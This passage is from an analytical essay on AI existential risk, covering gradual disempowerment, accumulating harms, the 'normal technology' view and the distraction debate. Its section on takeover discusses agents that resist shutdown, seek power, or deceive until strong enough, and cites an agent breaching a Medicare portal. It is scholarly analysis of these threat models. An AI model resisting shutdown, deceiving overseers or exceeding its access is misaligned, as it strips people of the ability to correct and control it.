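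Even that would not be an existential catastrophe, so Bales needs a further step, which he admits is speculative. A few people, companies or states might gain so much power from AI, surveillance and automated armies that nobody could remove them, which is the danger of stable totalitarianism. Or organisations might hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors who do so are beating them. The AI systems might then serve narrow interests or optimise for proxies such as GDP, and people might be unable to regain control. Bales also thinks that AI agents could more easily take over a society in polycrisis.

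### What happens when institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen while everything seems to be going well. Their argument has six core claims, which reduce to something like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and judgement.
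2. AI could do most of that work better or more cheaply, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that don't need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. When people lose influence over one of these systems, it becomes harder to keep their influence over the others.
5. Therefore people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it.

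In the economy, money ties institutions to people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

People might still get richer for a long time. Suppose human spending makes up 99% of an economy and grows by 2% a year. The other 1% is spending by AI systems on computers and energy for their own operations, and it grows by 20% a year. After 50 years, people would be spending 2.7 times as much, but AI spending would make up 97% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

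States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to attend to its citizens. Automated police and soldiers would remove another limit on governments, because they would not hold back against protesters the way security forces in Leipzig did in 1989. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it began.

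Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that destroyed all its followers would disappear with them. If AI systems can invent ideas and pass them on to one another, ideas would no longer have that limit. People may also come to prefer endlessly patient AI companions, and so get more of their news and opinions from AI. Human culture could still flourish on the margins. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whom produce remarkable art with modern tools but have little influence over the states they live in.

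Taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, an obvious way to use one system to correct another, would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. They suggest measuring how much of GDP AI controls, taxing its revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

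The comparison with oil states is useful but doesn't prove much. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most democracies because they vote. Institutions can therefore serve people whose work they don't need, at least for some decades. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its people to run the country, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. No society has yet tested what happens when almost nobody's work is needed.

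This argument also requires AI far more capable than a camera that reads number plates or a program that ranks posts. The harm is ordinary in that nobody intends it and each system works as designed, but it happens only if AI can replace people in nearly everything.

### How much damage is too much?

Kasirzadeh writes of critical thresholds but leaves estimating them to other research. Suppose the country with 120 incidents a month expands its services until it can handle 130 when it has no backlog. If a bad month leaves a backlog of 90, the country can still handle 121 a month and will slowly recover. If the backlog is 110, it can handle only 119, and the backlog will keep growing. The threshold is a backlog of 100, and it would be 200 if the country could handle 140 incidents a month with no backlog.

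Nobody has comparable figures for a real society. This makes the argument hard to test, because a decade without a collapse could mean either that society is coping or that the damage is still building up. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that complexity is a reason to look for warning signs and run simulations. That is good advice, but it gives no reason to think a threshold is near until someone identifies the warning signs.

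Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, objects to the idea because of how he defines an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes his view that it is "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in total. Her own story ends in such an event, the attack on the power grids, so the disagreement is partly about whether to study that event or the preceding years that made it catastrophic.

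Gradual disempowerment may have no decisive moment. But Bales uses another of Ord's definitions, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could plausibly happen slowly. Kulveit and colleagues note that Nick Bostrom included a slow erosion of human potential in a 2002 list of existential risks. Ord's wording may affect which risks researchers study, but it doesn't determine whether a slow catastrophe is possible.

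### Recovery, benefits and probability

Societies have recovered from terrible losses, as Europe did after the Black Death killed at least a third of its people in the fourteenth century. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected, and that covid showed how quickly a regional crisis can now spread worldwide. Covid is an awkward example, though, because world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the next year. International connections spread the virus but also helped scientists develop vaccines within a year. Her reply would be stronger for a collapse that hit every region at once, since no unaffected region could send help.

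A better answer comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that cruel or badly run systems eventually failed in the past because they depended on people, and that AI could remove this dependence. If they are right, past recoveries are a poor guide to the future. But their argument holds only if AI can replace nearly everyone, so it doesn't support an argument about today's narrower systems.

Bales openly sets aside the benefits of AI. The same technology that helps attackers break into a hospital's computers can help the hospital find its weak points first. Harms can also reduce one another, since a dramatic accident can lead to stricter rules, such as the trading halts that followed the flash crash. Bales replies that in the worst scenarios the harms will outweigh such effects. That is a fair description of a bad scenario, but it doesn't show how likely the scenario is.

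A catastrophe is also less likely if it depends on a long chain of conditions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI causes several serious harms, a 50% chance that these harms then interact badly, and a 5% chance that the interaction causes an existential catastrophe. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 2%. If the last step could happen in three independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the overall probability would rise to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but nearly all the uncertainty in such a calculation comes from the last step, where there is the least evidence. Bales replies that the stakes justify investigating the risk anyway, which seems right even at 2%.

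Others put the danger far higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Such an estimate is a personal judgement, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI's harms will be serious but probably not existential. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control.

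Narayanan and Kapoor argue that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that changing how people and organisations operate takes longer still. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In risky fields, mistakes slow adoption further. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on what doctors already knew.

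If adoption takes decades, people have time to notice harms and correct them. Some evidence for slow adoption is old, such as an estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5–3.5% of American work hours in August 2024. Adoption has also been much faster in some of the fields that matter most for surveillance and influence. Flock's number-plate cameras spread across the United States in less than a decade, and a social media company can change all its users' feeds almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is a bad precedent, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

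In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, support for authoritarian rule, inequality and loss of trust matter more than rogue machines. They write that Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk still depends heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about people and companies using AI to pursue their own interests. They think the resulting harms are unlikely to be existential but still "extremely serious".

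Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. For the country with too many incidents, this means being able to handle 140 a month instead of 130. It includes protecting the free press and whistleblowers, reporting AI failures, and giving defenders good AI tools. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies because many products would then share the same weaknesses, as Windows computers did when worms spread among them in the 2000s.

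In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view for a time of much faster progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster while keeping them safe.

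Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. Their essay announces a research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have a stake in the claim. But the vast majority of the 386 experts surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) also wanted a highly coordinated effort to build resilience, starting with institutions. Their support doesn't show which measures would work.

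### Is takeover by capable agents the greater danger?

Kasirzadeh summarises two ideas behind the case for worrying more about takeover. The first is that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very intelligent machine could pursue something worthless or harmful. The second is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. A capable agent might therefore seek power, and harm people who got in the way, without malice.

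The best argument for ranking the danger of an AI agent that resists shutdown above accumulating harms is that there is a clear reason its damage would be permanent. An agent that expected people to switch it off would have a reason to prevent them, and each resource it gained would make it better at doing so. Engineers repairing a blackout or auditors checking a bad hospital algorithm don't face that resistance. Most accounts of accumulating harm give no equally clear reason why people couldn't eventually recover.

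Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They argue that nobody would trust a machine with important decisions before it had handled less important ones well. A robot that broke the law to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would soon be taken out of service. The usual reply is that a deceptive agent would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

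In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. The OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is better evidence against the essay. The breach was very far from a takeover, but it showed that a developer may give an agent access to the internet before knowing how the agent will behave.

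Takeover and accumulating harm could also make each other more likely. Bales argues that an AI would not need to be as capable to take over a society in polycrisis, because people might already have given it considerable power and would be worse at noticing the danger and agreeing on a response. Concentrated power may also be easier to seize. Some historians use this to explain why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more widely spread.

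The evidence for ordinary harms from AI is much better than the evidence for an AI takeover, but there is a stronger explanation of how a takeover could be permanent than of how ordinary harms could be. Which danger is greater therefore depends mostly on how soon AI agents can outmanoeuvre whole governments and whether they would want to.

The two dangers can call for opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available so that defenders can use them, but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Kasirzadeh proposes having separate bodies watch for accumulating harm in each sector, with central oversight of the most advanced AI. This would work for monitoring, but somebody would still have to decide whether to allow the release of a powerful open model.

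### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as surveillance. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in which the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

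*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that making extinction a global priority would take resources away from work on privacy, biased decisions and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers have limited time and money. It also argues that rules written for one danger can hinder work on another. For example, restricting the open release of models might help contain a rogue AI, but could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

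They also expect warning signs long before AI could kill everyone. AI still depends on people to mine metals, build power stations and make chips, and each step towards automating that work would give people a chance to intervene. This is a reasonable argument against immediate panic, but it is less reassuring if the steps are profitable and each looks harmless, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

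*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the distraction claim in three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, even after reading the catastrophic headlines. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or" between immediate and existential risks.

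*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments measured what people worried about after reading headlines, while Richards and colleagues are mostly concerned with laws, research time and money. A member of parliament can worry equally about face recognition and extinction but still have time to write only one bill. To test the distraction claim, researchers would have to compare how legislators and funders divided their efforts before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

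Extinction may also be a poor subject for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who want stronger AI rules might therefore do better to talk about those topics, even if extinction is their main concern.
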